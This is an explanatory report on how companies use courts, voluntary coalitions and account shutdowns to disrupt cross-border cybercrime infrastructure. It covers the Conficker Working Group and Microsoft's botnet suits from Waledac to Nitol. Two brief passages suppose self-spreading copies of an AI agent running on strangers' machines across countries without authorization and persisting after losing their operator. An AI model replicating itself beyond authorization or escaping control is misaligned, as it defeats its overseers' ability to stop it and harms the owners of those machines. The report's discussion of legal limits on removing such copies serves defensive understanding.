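# Company-led legal and technical action against cross-border infrastructure abuse

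## Why infrastructure abuse crosses borders faster than states can act

Cybercriminals and state hackers mostly rely on the same internet services as everyone else. They rent servers, register domain names and open accounts, often under false identities, and use them to steal passwords, spread malicious software or spy. A takedown disables the servers, domains or accounts an abusive network depends on. Police run some takedowns, but since about 2009 private companies have led many others by going to court, acting together with other firms or enforcing their own terms of service.

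RaccoonO365 shows how far such a network can spread. The service sold criminals ready-made kits for imitating Microsoft's emails and sign-in pages. According to *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its own cases, criminals used the kits to steal at least 5,000 Microsoft 365 credentials in 94 countries from July 2024 on. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that a federal court in New York had ordered the seizure of 338 domains. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, helped dismantle other parts of the operation. Arrests in Nigeria followed in December.

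Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), a team of lawyers and investigators active since 2008, handled the plaintiff's side of that case. The unit brings civil suits against cybercrime infrastructure, refers suspects to the police, and passes data about infected machines to internet providers and national response teams.

Suppose an operator in Russia uses a fake sign-in page to attack a clinic in Germany. The page sits on a rented server in the Netherlands, and its domain ends in .com, which an American company runs. A German prosecutor has jurisdiction over the crime but no direct power over the server, the domain or the operator. Meanwhile, the operator can rent a new server within minutes and buy a new domain for a few dollars.

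### Who controls each layer

Private firms run almost everything in this picture, and each of them can switch off a different part of it.

| Firm | What it controls | What it can switch off | What lies outside its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The master list of names under one domain ending, such as .com | Any name under that ending, or the address to which the name points | The server behind the name |
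| Registrar | The sale of individual names to customers | A customer's name | Names from other registrars |
| Hosting or cloud provider | The machines that customers rent | The server and the customer's account | Copies on another provider's machines |
| Internet access provider | The connection of homes and offices | Its own subscribers' traffic to a harmful address | Subscribers of other networks |
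| Software maker | The operating system or program on the victim's machine | Known malware, through security updates | Machines that do not take the updates |
| AI model provider | Access to the models on its own servers | A customer's account or API key | Models that people run on their own hardware |

An API key is a secret string that lets software use a paid online service, such as an AI model, through a customer's account. Anyone who steals the key can use the service at the customer's expense until the provider revokes it.

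The best layer at which to disrupt an abusive network depends on how its machines find each other. In a botnet, a set of infected computers that one operator controls remotely, the machines take instructions from a command-and-control server. In many botnets, they find that server by looking up a domain name. If the registry points the name elsewhere, the machines lose contact with the operator. Defenders usually have the registry point it to a sinkhole, a server they run to receive traffic from the infected machines. They can then identify the victims' addresses and warn them, but the malware stays on their machines. Redirecting the name does not work if the machines use the server's numerical address directly. In that case, the hosting provider has to act or access providers have to block the address.

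Criminals choose their suppliers with jurisdiction in mind. Some pay for bulletproof hosting, which is server rental from firms that ignore abuse complaints and legal requests. Location matters at other layers too, such as domain registration. Verisign, the registry for .com, is based in Virginia, so an American court can order it to redirect any .com domain wherever the buyer lives, but the court doesn't have that power over the registry for .ru.

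### Mutual legal assistance

The German prosecutor would ordinarily seek help from the other three countries through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence or enforcement in a criminal case. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) describes the typical steps, based on answers from 36 member states of a cybercrime treaty and three observers.

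A prosecutor or police agency drafts a request for data held abroad. That state's central authority, usually the justice ministry or the prosecutor general's office, checks the text, translates it if necessary and sends it to its counterpart in the other state. The counterpart checks the request against its own law and passes it to a local prosecutor, who asks a court for an order. Once the court issues the order, the police collect the data, officials check the data against the request, and the response goes back through the same channels. A request that doesn't meet a formal requirement has to go through the process again.

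The committee concluded that response times of six to 24 months "appear to be the norm". That finding is old, and it rests more on shared impressions than on measurement because most of the states could not supply statistics. However, the European Commission's *E-evidence* page gives a similar figure, an average of 10 months. Both figures are for evidence requests. A request to seize the server itself would need the same kind of official cooperation, but the figures are at best a rough guide to how long that would take.

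Investigators respond by avoiding formal requests. In 2014 the Cybercrime Convention Committee estimated that informal exchanges between police forces outnumbered formal requests by between 10 to 1 and 50 to 1, although courts often cannot accept what the police obtain this way. Armenia and Belgium described a vicious circle in which the foreign state would do nothing without a formal request, but the request required information that only the foreign state could provide, and many investigators gave up.

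Authorities also request data directly from companies. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), from the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, counts 303,289 data requests sent by EU authorities to a sample of online service providers in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018. Google and Meta received 82% of them, and 76% of the requests succeeded. Police officers surveyed for the report largely considered mutual legal assistance too slow. Prosecutors and judges still mainly used formal channels, because they need evidence that will stand up in court. Even in ordinary criminal cases, then, the legal departments of a few American firms already handle much of what looks like cooperation between states.

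The EU has now made part of this practice mandatory. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, since 18 August 2026 an authority in one member state can order an online service provider in another to produce data within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Denmark is the only member state outside the scheme. An authority can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days and can extend that by 30 days. it-daily, a German technology news site, reports that the rules cover hosting companies, cloud providers and domain registrars. The Dutch host in the example would therefore have to give the German prosecutor data quickly, but the order would not oblige it to take the server offline.

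Russia is the harder part of the example, for reasons that have little to do with speed. Once a request arrives, the requested state controls every further step. The main treaty on the subject expressly allows a state to refuse if it considers the offence political or believes that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. A state may also not reply. Bulgaria, Estonia and Slovenia told the Cybercrime Convention Committee that some countries had refused to cooperate or had not replied. If the operator works for the government that receives the request, refusal is almost certain, and Russia's constitution in any case forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so a prosecutor may have complete evidence and still be unable to put the operator on trial.

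### The two conventions

States have tried to speed up and widen this cooperation by treaty. The older treaty is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Its parties must criminalize illegal access to computers and related acts, give their police powers to preserve and search data, and help one another. Each must also keep a contact point on duty around the clock. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, but Russia and China have never joined.

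A second protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators go directly to foreign registrars to ask who registered a domain, and to foreign service providers to ask who holds an account. By the same date, 48 states had signed it and four (Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia) had ratified it, one short of the five it needs to enter into force.

The General Assembly adopted a newer treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Russia initiated it, and both Russia and China have signed it, which gives it a reach that the Budapest Convention lacks. Like the Budapest Convention, it provides for quick data preservation and a 24-hour network of contact points. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime.

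The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is some way from entering into force. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), a Dominican newspaper article of 6 November, reports 95 signatories and three ratifications. The United Nations Treaty Collection listed 79 signatories in July, and 13 more states, including India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway, signed over four days in late September. The number of ratifications did not change. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three states as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, which all ratified between February and April 2026. The United States, where many of the companies that act against infrastructure abuse are based, did not sign in Hanoi. The State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the treaty, and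 the Dutch Treaty Database had recorded no American signature by 29 September 2026.

Even after ratifying the convention, states can limit their commitments under it. Vietnam declared that it would carry out the convention on the basis of cooperation agreements with other states and of reciprocity, and all three ratifying states rejected the clause that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* reports that Russia plans to put the convention before its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations whose extent is still unknown.

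Governments are meanwhile arguing about what to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Chinese and Russian proposals for a further protocol with new offences involving AI. China's proposal would make it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI, and could hold technical support and payment firms liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft includes the criminal use of AI and a catch-all clause for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. The EU, the UK, Norway and New Zealand first want evidence of a gap in existing law. They have a good case, since the convention's wording is technology-neutral and covers a break-in whether or not AI was used. In January 2026, negotiators could not even agree on rules of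 procedure for future meetings of the parties.

The more important limit for takedowns is that neither treaty lets one state order a company in another to switch something off. The request still goes to the other state's authorities, who may decline.

### Three routes for a company

A company that finds its products or customers under attack does not have to wait for states to act. It can coordinate voluntarily with other firms, which share their findings and each disable the part of the infrastructure they control. It can ask a civil court to order registries and hosting providers to act. Or it can use an account shutdown, in which a provider closes a customer's account under its own terms of service, without a court.

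Voluntary coordination can cover the most countries, because a registry anywhere can join, but it is the least binding, because any registry can decline. A civil order binds the firms within the court's power. In these cases the order is usually ex parte, meaning that the court grants it after hearing only one side, so that the operator has no warning or time to move. Some American judges also appoint a court monitor, who can approve the seizure of a defendant's new domains without a new lawsuit. An account shutdown can take effect within minutes in every country where the provider has machines, but it affects only that provider's service, and no judge examines the evidence beforehand.

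Companies often combine legal and technical action. In March 2020, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU) obtained a court order covering the US infrastructure of Necurs, a botnet that had infected over nine million computers by Microsoft's count, and worked with partners in 35 countries. The malware calculated in advance which domain names it would look up, and Microsoft reports that its analysts worked out the method and blocked over six million future names. Under a program called Statutory Automated Disruption, Microsoft also sends notices under American copyright law and similar laws elsewhere, which can get malicious infrastructure taken offline without formal litigation.

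Companies can act long before criminal courts do. Microsoft lists the seizure of 240 domains from Fake ONNX, another seller of phishing kits, under November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group in February 2026. Microsoft selects the cases on its list, so they are weak evidence of the average delay. Egypt and Nigeria were also willing to prosecute, but the entry on Star Blizzard, a Russian state-affiliated group, records the seizure of domains and no arrest.

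### What companies may not do

All three routes work on property controlled by a firm that is cooperating or bound by a court. None gives a company the right to enter someone else's machine, even one that is attacking its customers. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids intentional access to a computer without authorization. It exempts lawfully authorized investigations by government agencies but has no equivalent exemption for private defenders. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has a similar ban, and many other countries have adopted the rule because the Budapest Convention requires them to punish illegal access.

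A sinkhole is acceptable because infected machines contact it on their own and the defender only receives the traffic. Sending back a command to delete the malware is different because it changes a computer without the owner's consent. A software maker may clean a machine through updates that the owner has accepted. Police also need legal authority. In April 2021, the FBI obtained a warrant before removing hackers' access tools from hundreds of private Microsoft Exchange email servers, all of them in the United States.

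The restriction would matter most in an AI outbreak, in which copies of an AI agent run on machines in several countries without authorization and outside anyone's control. (An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself.) A cloud provider could delete the copies on its own servers, and a model provider could revoke the API key a copy used to reach its model. Neither measure would stop a copy that ran its own model on a stranger's office computer. Removing that copy would require the owner's consent or the legal authority of a state with jurisdiction over the machine.

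## Conficker and the volunteer coalition of 2009

Voluntary coordination had its largest early test against Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file). Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008 and entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had repaired four weeks earlier. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the repair in January 2009. That month the worm infected computers at the British Ministry of Defence, and the French and German armed forces also had serious infections.

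Software companies, researchers, registries and ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names worldwide, formed a coalition to keep the worm's author from using these machines. It had no court order and no budget of its own. The US Department of Homeland Security later paid for a history of the effort, the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which draws on interviews with 15 members. Those members also reviewed the draft, so its conclusions largely reflect the coalition's own views.

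### How defenders got ahead of the worm

Operators of earlier botnets usually gave their machines a few dozen fixed domain names to contact, and defenders learned to block them. Conficker's author replaced the fixed names with a formula that used the day's date to generate 250 random-looking names under five endings, including .com and .org. Every infected machine used the same formula and date, so they all produced the same list. The author could run the formula too, register one of the names and put a server behind it. The machines went through the list every three hours, and any that found the server would download new instructions.

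Researchers took apart a copy of the worm, extracted the formula and ran it for future dates, so they knew weeks in advance which domain names the infected machines would look up. Defenders could then register a name and point it to a sinkhole, or the registry could withhold it from sale. They had to secure every name on each day's list, because the worm's author needed only one.

Defenders who controlled the domain names could receive the infected machines' calls at a sinkhole, but they could not simply reply with an order to delete the worm, because it accepted only files that carried its author's digital signature. Some coalition members believed that an expert or a state could get around this protection with considerable effort.

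### Who paid for the names

In November 2008 FireEye, a security company, had used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye kept ahead of the operators for about two weeks, but then could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control of the botnet.

Conficker's list soon presented the same problem. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology by a member of ICANN's security staff, reports that the firm Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day in January 2009. That would cover a daily list of 250 names for each of the two versions of the worm then in circulation, or over 180,000 names a year. The firm paid for the names at first. Microsoft, Symantec, Kaspersky and the registrar eNom then contributed money, but Neustar, the registry for .biz, considered the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable".

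Neustar asked ICANN to waive the fee it collects on each registration. ICANN had never received such a request, but agreed. On 3 February, at a conference in Atlanta, ICANN managers met researchers, an FBI representative and the three companies that ran the five original domain endings (Verisign, Afilias and Neustar). The companies volunteered to block the names in their own systems, and ICANN undertook to deal with any contract terms that prevented this. After that, nobody had to buy most of the names, but the registries did the work without payment.

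Version B of the worm, released in late December, added three country endings, including China's .cn. Members expected difficulty with the Chinese registry because it has close ties to the government, but it agreed to help soon after a public holiday. The Rendon Group reports that the registry blocked all the affected names and, according to some analysts, took over names that belonged to other people without checking them. The request went from one technical body to another and did not depend on a treaty. But China ran its own sinkhole, and attempts to share the data with the United States caused conflict in the group.

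On 12 February the coalition announced itself as the Conficker Working Group, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. By then the group held every domain name on the lists for the next ten days.

### From 250 names a day to 50,000

Conficker's author responded within weeks with version C, which Microsoft calls D. It would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April 2009. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) puts the number of domain endings at 110, as does Piscitello. The Rendon Group gives 110 in some places and 116 in others. Most of the endings belonged to countries.

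The daily list was 200 times as long as before. Defenders would have to secure about 18 million names a year instead of 91,000, or an average of some 450 a day for each domain ending. They were far more likely to miss one, but each machine would try only 500 of the day's 50,000 names. If the machines picked at random and the author got hold of n names, the share of machines that found at least one in a day would be roughly 1 − (1 − n/50,000)^500. About 1% of the machines would find a single missed name, and the author would need 69 names to reach half of them. With the old list, every machine that was online could find a single missed name.

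Recruiting the registries was harder for the defenders, who had about three weeks to do it. No treaty required a country's registry to help, and ICANN could only ask. Its staff and regional representatives sent each registry a list of the names under its ending and a briefing on the threat. Some of the contact details in ICANN's records were wrong or led to people who had no authority to act. It helped that Afilias also ran the technical side of about a dozen country endings, including those of India, Belize and Honduras.

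Some registries wanted to check their national rules first, and some refused to block names without a court order. Piscitello points out that even a day's delay is a problem when the list of names changes daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. The great majority cooperated, and 1 April passed without an update to the worm. The Rendon Group states that the coalition blocked every name that day, but it also says that a few registries thought the request would break their countries' rules, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

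Some of the generated names already had owners. Southwest Airlines owned one that infected machines were due to contact on 13 March, and traffic from millions of them could have overwhelmed the site behind it. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes. Members investigated each such case, and if they could not verify that a site was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it down. No judge or regulator supervised these decisions. According to the Rendon Group, a few legitimate sites were shut by mistake and quickly restored.

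Registry staff also had to keep spending time on the blocking. Nearly all the country registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some later said they would stop. Piscitello concludes that blocking at the registry does not scale, because a malware author can always add more domains to the list and spread them over more registries.

### What got through

The coalition's worst errors came before 1 April, while the list of domain names was still short. In March, members failed to register two or three of them (the Rendon Group gives both figures), mainly through human error. Most members were volunteers with other jobs and had little time to double-check the lists. Conficker's author used the missed domains to move nearly a million machines to version C.

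Machines infected with version C could also pass updates directly to one another, which blocking domain names could not prevent. On 7 or 8 April, a week after the blocking had apparently succeeded, the worm's author used these direct connections to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Some coalition members came to think that the 50,000 domain names had been a decoy to keep them busy.

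*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the fake antivirus cost $50 to $100 and that close to a million people bought it. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested a number of people connected with the $72 million fraud. No one had publicly identified the worm's author when the Rendon Group finished its report.

Nearly every member interviewed thought the group had succeeded in its main aim, keeping the author from controlling the botnet. The evidence supports this for versions A and B, which made up most of the botnet. Asghari and colleagues, who were outside the group but had access to its sinkhole logs, also judge that the group mostly cut the infected machines off from their operators. It is less certain that the group prevented a major attack. The Rendon Group observes that the author did not seem to have tried very hard, and that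 publicity may have been a deterrent.

### The machines stayed infected

Cleaning the machines went much worse. Members used terms such as "absolute failure" for the attempt, and some thought the task had been impossible from the start. The coalition needed help from about 110 registries to cut off control of the machines, but cleaning them required the help of millions of owners. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the coalition's documents, reports infections on over 12,000 separate networks a day.

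The worm also resisted removal by switching off Windows updates and blocking access to security companies' websites. Version B could reinfect a cleaned computer from a USB stick, and organizations told the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, that their machines caught the worm again after a restart. Access providers could warn their customers, but coalition members approached them through personal contacts, without a common plan. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who led the coalition in its later phase, complained in a Canadian newspaper that the law against running programs on other people's computers also stopped defenders from releasing a kind of vaccine.

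Counts of the infected machines differ because researchers measured different things. Many sinkhole figures are counts of internet addresses, and one machine can appear under several. In Germany a home connection typically got a new address every day, while a Dutch subscriber could keep one for months. The later figures come from Asghari and colleagues, the internet data company DomainTools, and *Conficker worm*, an unsigned encyclopedia article that is the weakest of these sources.

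| Period | Number | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million | Estimate of computers with version A | The Rendon Group |
| Peak | 15 million | Estimate by the security firm F-Secure, too high according to others | The Rendon Group |
| October 2009 | About 7 million | Estimate of systems with version A, B or C | Piscitello |
| Mid-2010 to mid-2011 | 1.7 million | Detections by Microsoft's security products | *Conficker worm* |
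| 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Sinkhole logs | Asghari and colleagues |
| 2015 | Over 700,000 | Internet addresses seen routinely | DomainTools |
| Mid-2015 | About 400,000 | Not stated | *Conficker worm* |
| 2019 | About 500,000 | Not stated | *Conficker worm* |

The numbers fell a great deal, but the table can't show how fast, and the apparent rise after 2015 may come only from a change of method. Asghari and colleagues measured the decline better, using sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. To limit double counting, they used the average number of addresses per hour in each of 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, long after the coalition had cut off the author, because the worm could spread without instructions. After the peak, the number of infected machines followed the curve H × e^(−γt), where H is the height of the peak and t is the number of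 weeks since. The median γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37% a year, or by half about every 18 months.

The study mainly tested whether national anti-botnet centres had sped up the cleanup of infected computers. Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had set up these centres to warn owners through their access providers and help them remove malware. The researchers found no visible effect. Few countries had centres, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, and staff at the German centre said that much of the country's response had come before it opened. Two North American access providers said warnings often failed because some customers repeatedly ignored them and others cleaned their machines but soon caught the worm again.

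Countries' levels of digital development and rates of software piracy explained much more, together accounting for 78% of the variation in peak infection between countries after allowing for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their software. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims were probably slower than other people to replace their computers. In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari said the remaining victims "might remain infected forever".

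Abandoned infections can still do harm, because a machine that stays vulnerable to one worm is often vulnerable to others. Asghari and colleagues compared their Conficker logs with the sinkhole logs of GameoverZeus, a later criminal botnet, and found that 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses appeared in both. The overlap was 6% in a stricter, day-by-day comparison.

A botnet can survive even an attempt to remove its malware, as the more recent case of Mozi shows. Mozi infected routers, video recorders and similar devices, which passed the malware to one another without a central server. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program to remove it. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, close to the numbers earlier researchers measured before the takedown (*MoZombie*).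 The surviving copies still spread through old flaws, with no sign of the original operators. A self-spreading AI agent could likewise keep running after losing its operator.

### What members wanted from governments

One member described the US government's part in the coalition as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", a remark that Route Fifty (2011), a news site for public officials, quoted when the Rendon Group's report appeared. This was a little unfair, since the government had funded the research institute SRI, whose analysis of the worm the coalition relied on. But the government's computer emergency team joined the mailing list only in mid-March 2009. Police forces from several countries followed the lists but did not formally contribute. Members complained that they gave the government information and got little back, and that officials had presented members' research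 in classified briefings without naming them. In May 2009 President Obama criticized the "disorganized response to Conficker", which members took as a reference to the federal agencies.

Members disagreed about what governments should have done. One thought fighting such malware was "not really the government's job", while another called it "the sort of thing government ought to be doing". Several wanted the US government to support the work without leading it, because American leadership would have made cooperation with other countries political. Their suggestions were mostly modest: money for shared tools, a few paid staff, a formal way to warn the government, and clearer law on whether competing firms that cooperate against malware risk an antitrust case.

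Members agreed more about policing, and every member who raised the subject wanted stronger law enforcement. Companies could contain the botnet but not arrest its author. One member said, "Industry is essential, but can only keep a lid on the problem". Some experts held back from helping the police because they feared being drawn into court disputes over how they had handled evidence.

Some members also doubted that volunteers could manage two such emergencies at once. One saw no chance, though another believed they would have found a way. A third thought two had already coincided, and that Zeus, a botnet used for theft, had grown so large because everyone was working on Conficker.

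Piscitello argued for permanent structures alongside the volunteers. His employer, ICANN, created a procedure that let registries for generic domains such as .com quickly get contract waivers in an emergency, and proposed a standing response centre for attacks on the domain name system. ICANN therefore had an interest in the conclusion that informal cooperation was not enough. Piscitello did not want to replace informal cooperation, because some registries would refuse to take part under any arrangement and a purely formal system could exclude people for political or legal reasons.

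## The court order, from Waledac in 2010 to the No-IP error in 2014

During the fight against Conficker, some registries refused to block domain names without a court order. In February 2010 Microsoft obtained such an order against the Waledac botnet from a federal court in Virginia. This was the first civil takedown by the company's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), and it became the model for later ones. By July 2021 Microsoft had brought 23 such cases, according to ZDNet.

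### Waledac, step by step

Waledac mainly sent spam. In *Cracking Down on Botnets*, Microsoft's announcement of the case, Cranton estimated that the botnet consisted of hundreds of thousands of computers and could send over 1.5 billion emails a day. ICANN's 2011 slides, *DNS Abuse*, give a lower figure of 70,000 to 90,000 computers cut off by the takedown.

Microsoft first spent months investigating, with help from Symantec, the Shadowserver Foundation and several universities. *Civil Cyberconflict* (Hiller, 2015), a law-review article on eight of Microsoft's suits, reconstructs what they found from the court papers. Infected computers behind firewalls sent the spam. They received their orders through other infected machines, which stood in front of a further layer of servers that hid the operators' own. The IP addresses changed constantly, but the layers used 273 domain names (Microsoft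 later added four) to find one another.

Microsoft considered and rejected gentler methods. A warning letter would not force anyone to act quickly, and ICANN's procedure for domain disputes would give the operators time to register new names and update the malware. The company instead drew up a complaint against 27 "John Does", the placeholder name American courts use for people the plaintiff cannot identify. It asked the court to seal the papers and to rule ex parte, without hearing the defendants.

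On 22 February a judge granted a temporary restraining order. It required Verisign, the registry for .com, to lock the domain names, remove them from the file computers use to find where each name leads, and preserve evidence. The names were offline within 48 hours. Microsoft posted a $54,600 bond, which, according to Hack-igations' *Cyber Defense Law Botnet Computer Crime* (2011), would compensate the defendants if the order harmed them without justification. Waledac's machines could also pass instructions directly to one another, so researchers disrupted those connections by technical means. Microsoft says it also redirected traffic to its own sinkholes.

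Once the domain names were offline, Microsoft had to notify the defendants. It emailed every address in the registration records and published the court papers on a website, with Chinese translations because some registrants had given Chinese details, which were probably false. It also promised to send the papers through China's Ministry of Justice under the Hague Service Convention, the treaty on delivering court documents abroad.

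No operator came to court, but Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reports an attempt to knock the company's law firm offline and a threat against one of the researchers. Microsoft presented both incidents to the court as evidence that the defendants knew about the suit.

One domain owner, Stephen Paluck, came forward. He owned debtbgonesite.com, had handed control of it to someone else, and said he had no idea the botnet was using it. Microsoft bought the name from him and helped him clean his computer. It also dropped a second party, name-services.com, after making sure the botnet's domains there were shut off.

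A temporary restraining order expires after 14 days unless the court extends it, so Microsoft obtained a preliminary injunction, which kept the domains locked while the case continued. It then asked for a default judgment, which a court can give against defendants who have had notice and do not answer. A magistrate judge recommended one in September and gave the defendants 14 days to object. On 27 October, eight months after the first order, the district judge permanently transferred 276 domains to Microsoft.

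Microsoft reported that the botnet's communications stayed down and that there were no new infections. The number of infected internet addresses fell about 9%, from nearly 64,000 in late July to just over 58,000 at the end of August. As with Conficker, the defenders had taken away the operators' control but left the malware on the machines. Cranton had admitted this three days into the operation.

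### What a company has to prove

American courts normally hear both sides before issuing an order. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows an exception if sworn facts clearly show that the plaintiff will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require it.

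Microsoft argued against warning the operators because they would move the botnet and destroy evidence. It cited a 1979 decision in favour of Louis Vuitton, in which an appeals court allowed an unannounced order because the defendant could otherwise have disposed of the physical evidence. A closer precedent came in 2009, when the Federal Trade Commission used the same method to shut down an internet provider that hosted botnet controls.

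For an injunction, the judge also weighs whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether money could repair the harm, how the burden on the defendant compares with that harm, and what the public interest requires. When the defendants are anonymous, money can't repair the harm, because a company can't collect damages from people it can't find.

The plaintiff also needs a legal claim. No American statute gives companies a right to sue over botnets as such, so Microsoft assembled its case from older laws.

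| Claim | What the company must show | What Microsoft relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorization, and a listed harm such as total losses of $5,000 | Waledac's access to its computers and its customers' |
| CAN-SPAM Act | Commercial email with false sender details or other banned features, and harm to the company as an internet provider | Spam sent to Hotmail users |
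| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Use of its marks that confuses customers or damages a famous mark | Fake security software under Microsoft's name |
| Trespass to chattels | Harmful interference with its movable property, such as a server | Unwanted email and intrusions into its machines |
| Unjust enrichment | Profit that the defendants unfairly made at its expense | Waledac's use of its computers and software |
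| Racketeering law (RICO) | A pattern of crimes by an organized group, and injury to the company's business or property | The developers, sellers and money couriers of Zeus, a botnet used for theft |
| Negligence | Failure to take care that the defendant owed | Domain providers that let customers run botnets |

Microsoft made the first five claims against Waledac, along with related claims for intercepting email and for conversion, which is closely related to trespass. It added negligence in 2011, racketeering in 2012, and copyright in the 2020 Trickbot case. In 2026, it widened its use of racketeering law.

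Trademark law lets a judge order the unannounced seizure of counterfeit goods and the means of making them. Microsoft needed that power in 2011 against Rustock, a spam botnet, because its machines contacted their control servers by numerical address and blocking domain names would not have been enough. The judge added a handwritten note to the order requiring strict compliance with the trademark statute. US marshals, accompanied by Microsoft's lawyers and experts, removed the servers from data centres. Hiller cites one observer who saw Rustock's output fall from between 1,000 and 2,000 emails a second to one or two.

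To sue, Microsoft has to show that it was itself injured. A reader of Cranton's announcement questioned whether the company could sue, since the victims were the people whose computers the botnet had taken over. Against Waledac, Microsoft pointed to about 651 million attempts to deliver spam to Hotmail accounts in under three weeks of December 2009. It also had thousands of complaints from customers who blamed it for faults that the malware had caused. In the 2013 case against Bamital, which generated about three million fake ad clicks a day, the injury was lost revenue at Microsoft's search engine.

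Under this requirement, companies sue where their own business suffers, which may not be where the public suffers most. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer at the DCU, said in an interview that Hiller quotes, "We're not a charitable corporation, obviously." Hiller doubts that many other firms have enough at stake to do the same work.

### Why a court in Virginia can reach a .com name

Waledac's operators were probably in Eastern Europe, but their .com names depended on Verisign, which the Virginia court could order to act. A court still needs jurisdiction over absent defendants before it can decide what happens to their property. In 2011 Microsoft sued a Czech company and an individual in Virginia over Kelihos, another spam botnet. It argued that the court had jurisdiction because the defendants did business in the state and the botnet was active on computers there. The defendants settled, agreeing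 to disable the malicious subdomains and to check the identity of future customers.

Verisign had done nothing wrong, and the judge in the Rustock case asked what authority a court had to give orders to companies that nobody was suing. Microsoft cited the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their jurisdiction effective. Courts had already used it to make telephone companies help with wiretaps. In the Zeus case of 2012, the court told Microsoft to pay the registries the going rate for their work. None of them had been paid for blocking Conficker's names.

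The court's power was limited abroad. It told ICANN to forward the same order to foreign registries, but a later injunction in the case "respectfully requests, but does not order" their help, so a foreign registry could decline.

American courts also had no authority over servers abroad. In 2013 Microsoft sued the operators of ZeroAccess, which used 18 servers in Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland. A court in Texas could only ask the hosting companies to disconnect them, but it ordered 45 American access providers to block traffic to and from the servers' addresses, which protected computers in the United States. When the operators moved to new addresses, it took Europol and the German police to track them down. The operators then sent their machines a last message that read "White Flag".

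A judgment also rarely affects the operator. In *Microsoft Corp. et al v. John Does 1-39* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York recorded the default of 35 defendants in November 2012, almost eight months after the Zeus suit began. The court had accepted notice by email and internet publication. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2012), a commentary by a specialist in international procedure, notes that the Hague Service Convention did not apply, because its terms exclude people whose address is unknown.

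Identifying a defendant did not necessarily help Microsoft. It named a Russian defendant, Chupakhin, in the Bamital case, but *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014) records that nobody had objected to the proposed default judgment by 1 April 2014, 14 months after the complaint. Hiller found no sign that Microsoft had collected damages from any botnet operator. She also warns that the strategy depends on the registries and ICANN remaining in the United States.

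### Nitol and the settlement with 3322.org

The Nitol case of 2012 began by accident, when Microsoft bought new computers in China to test how many came with unlicensed software. One came with malware already installed and tried to contact a control server as soon as it was switched on. Microsoft traced the malware, called Nitol, to subdomains of 3322.org, a domain that Peng Yong's company ran in China.

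The company offered dynamic DNS, a service for people whose internet address keeps changing. A customer gets a fixed subdomain, such as anna.3322.org, and the provider updates the address behind it. People use these names to reach a computer or camera at home. Criminals like them because they can move a control server without losing contact with the infected computers. Microsoft counted 70,000 malicious subdomains at 3322.org, linked to 500 strains of malware.

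Peng was in China, but the registry for .org is American, so Microsoft could use the same procedure as before. However, a registry can redirect only a whole domain, because the owner assigns the subdomains and the registry has no record of them. On 10 September Microsoft asked the court in Virginia for control of all of 3322.org, including the subdomains of customers who had nothing to do with Nitol, and the court agreed.

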